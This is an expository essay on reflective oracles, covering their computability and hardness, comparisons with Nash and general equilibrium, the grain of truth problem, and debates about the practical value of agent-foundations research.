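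An exactly reflective bounded oracle, which has no error, is at least as hard to find as an exact Nash equilibrium of a game with three or more players, a problem that is complete for FIXP. The proof uses a construction by Schoenebeck and Vadhan that replaces a player who has k actions with k − 1 players who have two each. The new players form a tree, and their choices of the left or right branch lead to one of the original actions. A game with three players who have ten actions each becomes a game with 27 players. An exact equilibrium of the new game yields an exact equilibrium of the old one. Short programs can compute the new players' payoffs, and Theorem 4.1 turns these players into queries.

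### Why no algorithm can compute a full oracle

A full reflective oracle answers queries about every program, including programs that never halt. No algorithm can compute one, even approximately. A short proof of this uses only programs that never consult the oracle, so the problem is uncomputable even without self-reference through the oracle.

Every ordinary program can be assigned a number. For each number e, let Dₑ be the machine that runs program e with e as its input and returns the result if it is 0 or 1. If program e never halts on that input, neither does Dₑ. Suppose an algorithm could estimate, to within 0.1, the probability that some reflective oracle answers 1 to (Dₑ, 1/2). We could then write a program d that takes any e, computes this estimate, and outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

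When program d runs on its own number, it outputs either 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, then D_d returns 0, so the oracle must answer 0 with certainty and the estimate can be at most 0.1, but d outputs 0 only when the estimate is above 1/2. If it outputs 1, then D_d returns 1, so the oracle must answer 1 with certainty and the estimate must be at least 0.9, but d outputs 1 only when the estimate is at most 1/2. Both cases are impossible, so the algorithm cannot exist.

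An oracle that only has to be reflective within some error smaller than 1/2 is no easier to compute. When Dₑ halts with output 0 or 1, its probability of returning 1 is 1/2 away from the threshold, so the same proof applies. With an error of exactly 1/2, an oracle can answer 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, without running anything.

### Approaching an oracle in the limit

Some uncomputable objects can still be approximated. A function f is limit-computable if an algorithm, given an input x and a stage number k, outputs a value φ(x, k) that converges to f(x) as k grows. Wyeth and colleagues describe this as approximation to arbitrary but unknown precision. They call a function estimable if an algorithm can approximate it to any precision chosen in advance, which is a much stronger property.

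The halting problem shows the difference between computing an answer and computing guesses that are eventually correct. We can guess whether a program ever halts by running it for k steps and answering yes if it has halted and no otherwise. As k increases, the guess for any given program changes at most once and is eventually correct. But if the answer is still no after a trillion steps, the program might halt on the next one.

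Kakutani's theorem gives no reason to expect a reflective oracle to be even limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues remark that the original proof left open whether the oracle belonged anywhere in the arithmetical hierarchy, a standard ranking of uncomputable problems. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein proved that, for machines that output 0 or 1, at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues later extended the result to machines with any finite set of outputs.

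Other reflective oracles are not limit-computable. If a machine never halts on any input, the definition allows the oracle to answer 1 for some inputs and 0 for others, in any pattern. Any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s can serve as the answers about this machine, and these answers can be extended to a full reflective oracle. There are uncountably many such sequences but only countably many algorithms, so most of the sequences are not limit-computable, and neither is any oracle that contains one of them.

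### How the approximation works

The algorithm lists all queries in a fixed order and builds an oracle in stages. At stage k, a candidate assigns each of the first k queries a probability of answering 1, rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The number of candidates is finite at each stage but grows quickly, reaching about 10³⁰ by stage 10.

To test a candidate, the algorithm runs the machines in those queries for k steps and uses the candidate to answer their oracle calls. It stops any machine that makes a later query, and it reduces the probability of each oracle answer by 2⁻ᵏ to allow for rounding. The calculated probabilities are therefore never too high for any full oracle that the candidate approximates. The algorithm rejects the candidate if a machine returns 1 within k steps with probability above p but the candidate does not answer 1 with certainty, and it applies the corresponding rule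 to answers of 0. It also requires the answers about each machine to fall from 1 to 0 as the threshold rises, with at most one threshold where the answer is random.

If a candidate passes at stage k, the algorithm looks for a candidate at stage k + 1 that also passes and changes none of the earlier probabilities by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If there is none, it returns to an earlier stage and tries another candidate.

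The machine L, which queries the oracle about (L, 1/2) and returns the opposite of the answer, shows how the candidates get closer to an oracle at later stages. Suppose L's query is among the first three on the list and L runs for at most three steps. At stage 3, if a candidate answers 1 to this query with probability x, the calculated probability that L returns 1 is 1 − x − 1/8, and the calculated probability that it returns 0 is x − 1/8. Only the values 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8 pass for x. At stage 4, 7/16, 1/2 and 9/16 pass, and by stage 10 every value that passes is within 1/1024 of 1/2.

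The proof that this search never runs out of candidates relies on the existence theorem. Rounding any reflective oracle's probabilities at every stage gives an infinite sequence of candidates that all pass, each extending the one before. Since each stage has only finitely many candidates, the search can return to any stage only finitely often, so its choices at that stage eventually stop changing. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the limit of these choices is a reflective oracle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that this search has something to find, just as Nash's theorem does for the grid search for approximate equilibria.

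The error is unknown because the algorithm cannot determine which of its choices are final. Let G be a machine that checks even numbers in turn for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. G returns 1 if it finds one and otherwise runs forever. The algorithm might answer 0 to (G, 1/2) early on and keep that answer for billions of stages. If G then found a counterexample, the algorithm would have to change this answer and might have to revise every later one. If the conjecture is true, 0 is a correct answer, but no stage of the algorithm confirms it. Starting with 1 would avoid the problem for G but not for a similar machine that returns 0 when it finds a counterexample. By the argument about Dₑ, no way of choosing the first guesses avoids all such revisions.

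By this measure, some reflective oracles are easier to approximate than AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that AIXI is not limit-computable, but that some agents whose expected reward is within ε of AIXI's are limit-computable. However, limit-computability does not bound how long an approximation takes to become good, so it is little help to someone who needs an answer by a deadline.

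### Finding a solution and checking it

Given an explicitly listed game and proposed strategies, a computer can quickly find the approximation error by calculating how much each player would gain by deviating, even without a method for finding better strategies. A proposed full reflective oracle cannot be checked this way. Running the relevant machine for long enough will reveal any wrong answer, but no finite number of tests can confirm that all the answers are right, and the error of a guess from the stagewise search is unknown.

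| Object | Can an algorithm find one? | Can an algorithm check a proposed one? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate equilibrium of an explicitly listed game | Yes, but probably not in polynomial time in the worst case if ε is small | Yes, quickly, by comparing payoffs |
| Exact equilibrium with three or more players | To any chosen precision, possibly in exponential time, since the exact probabilities may be irrational | Quickly if the proposed probabilities are rational, but there is no known fast way to tell whether a rounded proposal is close to an exact equilibrium |
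| Bounded reflective oracle for programs with a time limit | To any chosen precision, but approximate versions are already PPAD-hard | Quickly by sampling if the permitted error is not too small, but a tiny permitted error can require counting a circuit's accepted inputs |
| Full reflective oracle | No, although for some oracles an algorithm's guesses converge without a known error | No, although testing eventually exposes any wrong answer |

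## Whether the precedent supports existence results about agents

### The argument from precedent

No algorithm can compute a full reflective oracle or confirm that a proposed one is correct. Someone who thinks the existence proof is still worth having might appeal to the history of Nash equilibrium and argue as follows:

1. Nash's theorem proved valuable even though nobody has a fast general method for finding equilibria.
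2. Existence results about ideal agents are like Nash's theorem in the ways that made it valuable.
3. The lack of a practical way to build these agents therefore does not make the results worthless.

This wording of the argument is a reconstruction. Daniel Dewey came close to making it in 2017, when he led technical AI safety research at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. When he set out the case for mathematical research on ideal agents, he listed Nash with Faraday, Maxwell, Einstein and Turing as people whose basic science uncovered truths that were hard to predict. He did not mention that equilibria are hard to compute, and he doubted that the research would succeed.

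One valuable existence theorem about an object that nobody can find efficiently refutes the claim that all such theorems are worthless. A single example cannot show that existence results about agents are likely to prove valuable, because that depends on how often such results have succeeded.

Nash's theorem is not enough to support even the modest conclusion, because equilibria are intractable while a full reflective oracle is uncomputable. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given file, is a better precedent because no algorithm can compute it for every file. An ordinary compression program still gives an upper bound, since the compressed file and the decompressor together make up a program that prints the original. In 2005 Rudi Cilibrasi and Paul Vitányi used compressors to sort genomes, languages and pieces of music into sensible groups. So uncomputability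 does not make a definition useless either. But a compressor's estimate is never too low, whereas a guess about a reflective oracle's answer can be wrong in either direction, and even a bounded oracle may take a lot of computation to approximate.

### Chess with unlimited computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related case for what he calls unbounded analysis, or studying programs that would need impossibly large computers to run. He cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the work on reflective oracles took place. His main example is chess.

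In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside. But as Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* recounts, he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a chess position does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that, given enough time, would play perfectly by following every legal line of play to the end and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result. He estimated that a computer examining one line per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, after programmers had found several further ideas, such as ways to skip lines that cannot affect the choice.

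Yudkowsky concludes that people who cannot say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power do not yet understand what the problem is. This is true, but it does not settle what to work on first. Any practical solution would also work with unlimited computing power, so a researcher who finds one directly loses nothing by skipping the idealized one.

Chess is also a more favorable example than reflective oracles. Shannon's 1950 paper also described a practical approximation, which looks only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by features such as the number of pieces. Because chess is finite, the ideal program would eventually finish on an ordinary computer, whereas no program can compute a full reflective oracle. Yudkowsky's definition of unbounded analysis allows some uncomputable objects, but the success of chess programs is not evidence about those objects.

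On the other hand, unlimited computing power does not solve the problem of mutual prediction. Two programs that simulate each other never finish, however fast they run, and a halting oracle does not help them. Reflective oracles show that a consistent solution exists, somewhat as Shannon's search did for chess.

Yudkowsky also warns that an unbounded solution can fail by hiding the difficult part in a term that nobody has specified. Reflective oracles avoid this failure if the question is whether equally powerful agents can predict one another without contradiction. They don't avoid it if the question is how separate agents come to expect the same equilibrium, because the agents do so by sharing an oracle, and the definition doesn't specify which oracle they share or why.

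### How much of the value came from the theorem

Nash equilibrium has been a successful concept, but the argument depends on the existence theorem itself having been valuable. Some of the concept's success predates the theorem. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out an equilibrium between two sellers of mineral water. If production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus the total quantity on sale, a seller who expects the other to sell q earns x(1 − x − q) by selling x. This is largest when x is (1 − q)/2, so the only equilibrium is for each to sell 1/3. Cournot did not need a fixed-point theorem to find this equilibrium. Nash's theorem does not cover his market, because a seller can choose any of infinitely many quantities.

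The best practical results in game theory also depend little on Nash's theorem. Poker programs for two players rely on von Neumann's work and on learning algorithms. Drivers who switch one at a time to faster routes must reach an equilibrium because each switch lowers a quantity that cannot fall forever. In such cases, the method used to find an equilibrium also proves that it exists.

Some useful concepts have no general existence theorem. An evolutionarily stable strategy, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, is one that a small group of mutants cannot displace once a population has adopted it. Standard rock-paper-scissors has no such strategy, yet biologists have used the concept for decades. An existence theorem is evidently not enough to make a concept popular, either. Correlated equilibrium has one, as well as a fast algorithm for games whose payoffs are listed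 explicitly, but economists still use it less than Nash equilibrium.

Unlike worked examples, the theorem let economists define a model and discuss its equilibria before solving it, because they knew at least one existed. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta relied on the existence of an exact equilibrium to prove that a quasi-polynomial search for an approximate one would succeed, and Aumann and Brandenburger's condition on beliefs would be much less interesting if many games had no beliefs that met it. None of these uses required anyone to find the equilibrium, so an existence result about agents could be useful in similar ways. But for predictions and practical strategies, economists and programmers have relied mostly on games they could solve.

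### General equilibrium as a second case

Economics has another famous existence theorem of this kind. Léon Walras asked in the 1870s whether some set of prices could balance supply and demand in every market at once. He showed that there were as many equations as unknowns, which does not prove that a solution exists. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave a general proof in 1954, and Lionel McKenzie published another that year.

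A simplified textbook proof uses almost the same map as Nash's. Let the prices add up to 1. The excess demand for a good is the amount people want at those prices minus the amount available. Let the gain for each good be its excess demand, or zero if demand does not exceed supply, and reset the prices by the rule

new price = (old price + gain) / (1 + sum of all gains).

If demand is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, each good's gain equals its price times the sum of all gains. Multiplying both sides by the good's excess demand and adding up over all goods gives the sum of the squared gains on the left. The right side is zero, because people spend exactly what they earn and so price times excess demand adds up to zero. Every gain must therefore be zero, which means no good is in short supply.

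For example, suppose Ann owns one unit of bread and Bob owns one unit of wine. Ann spends a quarter of her income on bread and the rest on wine, and Bob spends half on each. If both prices are 0.5, together they want 0.75 units of bread and 1.25 units of wine. The gain for wine is 0.25, so the rule changes the price of bread to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 and the price of wine to 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. At these prices, together they want one unit of each. The rule happens to reach equilibrium in one step here, but in general it is no more reliable than Nash's map.

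Economists built practical models on this theory. In 1967 Herbert Scarf published an algorithm that approximates fixed points by following a path through small regions, much like the walk in the proof of Sperner's lemma. John Shoven and John Whalley used the algorithm in 1972 to estimate the effects of taxes on capital income in the United States. Governments and international organizations now use large models of this type to study taxes and trade, mostly with faster methods that have no good worst-case guarantee. But Leif Johansen had built a working model of the Norwegian economy in 1960 by approximating its equations with linear ones, so applied work could begin without Scarf's algorithm.

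The existence of an equilibrium implies little about how markets behave. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that if an economy has at least as many consumers as goods, the usual assumptions about individuals place almost no restrictions on total demand. Apart from some conditions on very low prices, total demand can be nearly any continuous function for which spending equals income. The assumptions therefore do not ensure that there is only one equilibrium, or that prices move toward an equilibrium. Scarf had shown in 1960 that in an economy with three goods, prices that rise with excess demand can cycle forever.

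The hardness results came later. In 2006 Bruno Codenotti and colleagues encoded two-player games in markets where each consumer wants goods in fixed proportions, so finding an equilibrium of such a market is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. In 2009 Xi Chen and colleagues proved PPAD-completeness for another simple family of markets, in which each good adds separately to a consumer's satisfaction, with diminishing returns. Kamal Jain, known for the remark about laptops and markets, found a polynomial-time algorithm for markets where satisfaction is linear in the quantities.

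General equilibrium supports the modest conclusion, because the theory remained useful even though the general problem is hard. It also suggests that an existence theorem becomes much more useful once people have special cases, approximations and data to use with it. Existence results about agents do not yet have much of this.

### The problem of citing only successes

Nash's theorem and the Arrow–Debreu theorem are famous because they succeeded. If mathematicians had proved 1,000 theorems about objects that nobody can find efficiently, and five had become important, someone who had heard of only those five couldn't tell whether there had been 995 failures or just one. The number of failures doesn't affect the modest conclusion that such a theorem can be important, but it does affect the bolder conclusion that a new one probably will be.

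The two examples are not independent either. Arrow and Debreu built on Nash's work and the mathematics he had used, and proved their theorem by treating the economy as a generalized game with an extra player who sets prices. Two successes from the same small group of ideas are weaker evidence than two from unrelated fields.

A fairer test would choose a group of similar results in advance and count the failures too. The group would naturally include Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, and Hutter's agent AIXI. Dewey looked for cases where such complete mathematical descriptions had helped anyone design, explain or repair a real AI system, and found none. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker benefit.

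Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, replied that AIXI had had limited influence partly because it combined ideas that researchers already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work to the basic theory of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. But these are famous successes too, so his examples have the same problem. One disappointing case also doesn't establish that the success rate is low. There are too few comparable theories of ideal agents to estimate that rate, so history gives little support for a confident forecast either way.

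### What ideal agents have in common with games

The argument also assumes that existence results about agents resemble Nash's theorem in the relevant ways. One reason Nash equilibrium stayed useful is that students can solve small games by hand and check whether the answers are sensible. Reflective oracles can also be worked out by hand when the set of queries is small. A few lines of algebra determine the oracle's answer about a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, or about two agents playing Matching Pennies. Working through these examples can reveal a badly chosen definition, and it does not require a full oracle.

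Equilibria are also easy to check when someone writes out the payoffs. An economist can guess an equilibrium from the structure of a model and then verify it, without an algorithm for finding it. Some bounded oracles are also easy to check, but a full oracle is not.

The greatest difference is that game theorists can observe the behavior they try to predict. They can watch people take penalty kicks, bid in auctions or play games in a laboratory, and can drop or amend Nash equilibrium where it predicts badly. There are no agents with reflective oracles to observe. Researchers could test programs that use approximate oracles for small sets of queries, but good results would be weak evidence about programs that must deal with an open-ended world. Researchers therefore have fewer chances to discover important errors in a theory of agents.

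The comparison with observation is arguably unfair, because a theory of ideal agents is not meant to predict anyone's behavior. It may be enough to show that an idea is free of contradiction, as Nash's theorem does for mutual best responses. This defense works for the claim that agents can reason consistently about equals, but it is less convincing when researchers expect the same theory to help engineers build AI systems. Engineers will need to know which properties still hold when the ideal agent is only approximated.

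### What the equivalence with games can support

The correspondence between reflective oracles and Nash equilibria appears to make the argument much stronger. Theorem 4.1 of Fallenstein and colleagues turns a game into queries to an oracle, and Theorem 5.1 turns any finite, closed and bounded set of queries into a game. For those sets, an oracle's answers and an equilibrium of the corresponding game are the same thing in different notation, so anyone who accepts that the equilibrium is worth studying has no reason to dismiss the answers as meaningless.

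But a translation also keeps the defects of the original. Finding the oracle's answers can be PPAD-hard, and when a game has several equilibria, the oracle's definition does not pick one. If finite oracles are only equilibria in another notation, they also add little to what game theorists already had. Any substantial new value has to come from cases Nash's theorem does not cover, such as agents that face unknown environments, do not have a list of the other players, or predict themselves.

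Uncomputability arises only in those extensions, which use infinitely many programs and so are not equivalent to a finite game. The precedent is therefore strongest for the part of the theory that adds least, and the extensions have to be judged by what researchers have proved with them.

### The grain of truth problem

The best evidence that reflective oracles add something comes from a problem about learning. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game, each starting with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might follow. The players update these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always choose what seems best given them. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using, a condition they called a grain of truth. They proved that the players then learn to predict one another, and that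 their play comes to resemble an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game.

The condition is hard to satisfy. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why adding the missing strategies does not work. Each player has a list of strategies that the other might use. If one player's best strategy is missing from the other's list, adding it changes the other player's beliefs and perhaps their best strategy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that one can restart the cycle. The lists therefore have to include, from the start, the best responses of players whose beliefs are based on them.

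Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example, a list of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy either cooperates until a fixed round and then defects forever, or cooperates indefinitely. All of them switch to permanent defection as soon as either player defects. A player who expects the opponent to defect for the first time in round 10 does best to defect in round 9, and that strategy is also on the list. The list therefore satisfies the condition, but it covers very little of what players might do.

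Including all computable strategies would be more interesting, but best responses can then fall outside the list. John Nachbar and William Zame showed in 1996 that even a single computable strategy may have no computable best response. Including every strategy does not work either, because there are uncountably many and no probability distribution can give each a positive probability.

Wyeth and colleagues consider the strategies that programs can carry out when they have access to a reflective oracle. Programs can be listed, but some never choose an action, and no algorithm can remove exactly those from the list. They don't need to be removed, because the oracle assigns the missing probability to actions, so every program defines a complete strategy. Another program can then act as a weighted mixture of all the strategies on the list. A player who models each opponent by this mixture gives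 some probability to everything the opponent might do. The player can also use the oracle to compare the expected rewards of actions, so a program on the same list can carry out a best response.

This gives the players a grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's convergence theorem applies. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time, even though they start with no commitment to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues regard this as a Bayesian justification for Nash equilibrium, since they see no convincing reason for a player to adopt an equilibrium strategy before learning how the opponent plays. A rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent has usually chosen rock might sensibly choose paper rather than randomize.

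The result has to get around two earlier impossibility theorems. Nachbar proved that in many repeated games no class of strategies can satisfy all four of a set of attractive conditions. One condition is that for every randomized strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that always chooses an action the randomized strategy plays with at least some fixed probability. The oracle class does not meet this condition because it contains a strategy that, in round t, determines what the t-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program on the list therefore chooses a different action from this strategy in at least one round.

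Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, two actions will almost never be exactly equally good, so rational players will not randomize. In Matching Pennies, players who do not randomize cannot both predict each other and respond well. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equally good. This removes the contradiction but makes the result depend on exact ties, an uncomfortable assumption for players who know their payoffs only approximately.

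A further theorem covers players who do not know what game they are playing and may not even know that there are other players. They use Thompson sampling instead of always maximizing expected reward. A player draws one hypothesis about the environment at random, with probabilities given by current beliefs, acts on it for a number of rounds and then draws again. This keeps players from permanently avoiding an action that they wrongly believe to be bad. For every ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches 1. The strategies are limit-computable if the players use a suitable oracle.

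Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein announced a solution to the grain of truth problem in 2016. In a 2025 paper, Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their paper corrects this. An error like this could go unnoticed for years partly because nobody could run the agents and see them fail.

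These theorems go well beyond translating Nash's result because, unlike the original correspondence, they derive equilibrium from learning by players who start with broad and uncertain beliefs. But they do not remove the practical difficulties of learning. In the Bayesian version, each player responds to their own rewards and the actions they have seen, without using the other players' payoffs, so the communication bounds of Babichenko and Rubinstein should still apply. If players care almost only about the current round, some games with many players would take exponentially many rounds to approach equilibrium. This does not contradict the convergence theorem, which sets no time limit.

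The assumption that all players use the same oracle is harder to defend, and Wyeth and colleagues themselves say it is hard to justify. They suggest that it may suit members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind, better than strangers. They also point out that an agent could use an oracle for its own predictions in an environment that contains no oracle, provided its hypotheses include that environment. This would help the agent learn about that environment, but it does not explain why two independently built agents would resolve their predictions of each other in the same way.

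### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective oracles have also filled a gap in the theory of agents that predict themselves. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts what it will do later instead of planning every future move. Catt and colleagues assumed in their convergence results that the agent's own strategy was among those it considered possible, but they did not construct a set of strategies with this property. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies available to programs with a reflective oracle form such a set. Other gaps remain in the argument that Self-AIXI behaves well, including a technical condition that nobody has verified for any such set.

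Meulemans and colleagues take self-prediction further by having agents form beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. This follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues instead follow causal decision theory, which considers only what an action would cause.

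The difference matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are the same as before: 2/3 each for mutual cooperation, 1/3 each for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. An agent believes that the other player will take the same action as it does with probability m, whichever action it takes. It expects 2m/3 given that it cooperates, and m/3 + (1 − m), or 1 − 2m/3, given that it defects. Cooperation therefore looks better whenever m is above 3/4, but a causal reasoner would still defect, even against an exact copy.

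For these agents, Meulemans and colleagues define new kinds of equilibrium. One is the subjective embedded equilibrium, in which every agent responds as well as possible to its own beliefs, which may include connections between its choice and the choices of others. They prove that agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth approach such an equilibrium. They also argue that an agent that favors simple hypotheses will expect other agents to resemble it, because a shorter program can describe a universe whose agents share much of their code.

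To satisfy the grain of truth condition, the paper introduces the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The paper proves that this predictor exists and offers it as an alternative to reflective oracles. One existence result has therefore led to another, and to a notion of rational play that differs from Nash's. This is a theoretical advance whether or not one accepts evidential decision theory, but it is not evidence that the approach works in practice, because the central agents are again idealizations. The paper does connect them to current AI systems based on models that predict both observations and actions, which may give researchers something to test.

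### The reviewers of 2016 and MIRI's reply

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains some of the most detailed criticism of this style of research. One of the three papers concerns a computer system for checking proofs about its own logic, and the other two concern how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that are too hard to settle. None of the papers is about reflective oracles, but several of the reviewers' objections apply to reflective oracles too.

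*Inductive Coherence* gives an algorithm for assigning such probabilities. A reviewer of the paper noted that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially. Its estimates converge, but the reviewer strongly suspected that no procedure could determine how close a given estimate was to its limit. Someone who had to decide after a short time would not know whether to trust the current estimate. A limit-computable reflective oracle has the same problem.

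Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals of inductive reasoning were uncomputable and still could not handle uncertainty about mathematics, so he read "doubly exponential" mainly as "computable" and counted that as progress. This is a fair answer if the aim is to understand what good reasoning would be. By the same standard, though, a full reflective oracle is not progress of that kind, because it is uncomputable.

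An internal reviewer objected to guarantees about what a system will eventually do. A system might satisfy *Inductive Coherence*'s conditions and yet be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The reviewer preferred research on whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and gave the example of Q-learning, a popular method for training AI systems. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good its options are, and researchers noticed this bias and devised a version that reduces it. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but thought the machine learning community would do it anyway and that MIRI could contribute more on neglected questions.

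Another reviewer found it close to "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when studying uncertainty that exists only because computing power is limited. This is a strong objection to some theories of mathematical uncertainty, but a weaker one to reflective oracles, because even agents with unlimited computing power face the problem of predicting each other.

Reviewers also doubted that obstacles from formal logic would matter to practical AI systems, which they expected to rely on rules of thumb. Soares replied that rules approximating an ideal that does not work probably will not work well either. This is reasonable for designs that simplify an ideal. But a rule of thumb need not approximate any known ideal, and showing that an ideal is consistent does not show that its approximations behave well. For example, the fixed points of Nash's map are exactly the equilibria, but players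 who apply the map repeatedly can circle them forever.

Soares cited reflective oracles as an example of unusual methods succeeding, because researchers had used them to settle whether a large class of strategies could contain a grain of truth. Before the reviews, he predicted that outside experts would be more likely to rate that work highly than the papers Open Philanthropy was sending out for review, but the published reviews do not test this prediction.

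### Dewey, Kosoy and Wyeth on usefulness

Open Philanthropy's reviewers judged individual papers, while Dewey's 2017 assessment concerned the whole program of describing ideal reasoning and decision-making from first principles. He estimated that if the program reached maturity and little other safety research took place, it would have about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build safe advanced AI. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to about 10 percent. His reasons included the lack of practical precedents, the small number of AI researchers who supported the program, and the possibility that approximations would lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

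Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Training on human examples and feedback has since become a standard part of building large language models, so he was right that such methods would fit the direction of the field. This does not show that they are enough to make AI systems safe. Soares had argued that a basic understanding of reasoning would help with many kinds of failure and would be hard to improvise late in development. Dewey still favored continued funding for some of this work. A 10 percent chance of a large benefit can justify a modest research program, but claiming such a chance is much weaker than claiming that the program will probably succeed.

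Vanessa Kosoy also wants a mathematical theory of agents, but one that accounts for limited computing power from the beginning. In her research program, a good theory should explain how an agent can do well with feasible amounts of data and computation. Existence theorems can still play a part in such a theory. In 2016 she and Alexander Appel defined optimal polynomial-time estimators, which assign something like probabilities to the answers of hard problems within a limited running time. They proved that these estimators exist in some settings.

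The hardness results for Nash equilibrium support her position. If PPAD is hard, a theory of efficient agents cannot guarantee that they will find an equilibrium in every game, so it has to guarantee something else, such as low regret. A theorist who begins with unlimited agents might not discover this until much later. A defender of the unlimited approach could reply that it separates two questions. Reflective oracles show that it is logically possible for equally powerful agents to predict one another, and complexity theory then shows how much computation they would need.

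Cole Wyeth, first author of the 2025 paper on the grain of truth problem, has written about what makes a theory of intelligence useful in practice. He compares AIXI with the Markov decision process, a simpler model in which the future depends only on the current state and action. He finds AIXI more elegant and general, but thinks the simpler model has probably been far more useful, because its assumptions made efficient algorithms possible. He still regards AIXI as an important guide to building and understanding advanced AI.

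He proposes three standards. Arbitrary choices in a theory's definitions should not matter much, an agent should be able to learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified, and the theory should have a smooth version that works with the gradual adjustments of modern machine learning. Reflective oracles do poorly on the first standard, since two valid oracles can lead the same players to different equilibria. The grain of truth theorems address the second, although they assume a shared oracle and do not bound how long learning takes. An oracle that is allowed to make small errors might be a starting point for the third, because its answers can change gradually near a threshold. But finding even an approximate oracle is PPAD-hard in the worst case, so a smooth version could be fast only on some sets of programs.

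Wyeth suggests that agent foundations researchers should plan how each project could lead to an implementation, and that decision theory from five years ago should typically be turning into machine learning papers today. Reflective oracles date from 2015, and the main results built on them are still theorems about ideal agents. Nash equilibrium would have met this standard early. Nash solved a small poker game in his 1951 paper, and Lemke and Howson published an algorithm for two-player games 13 years later.
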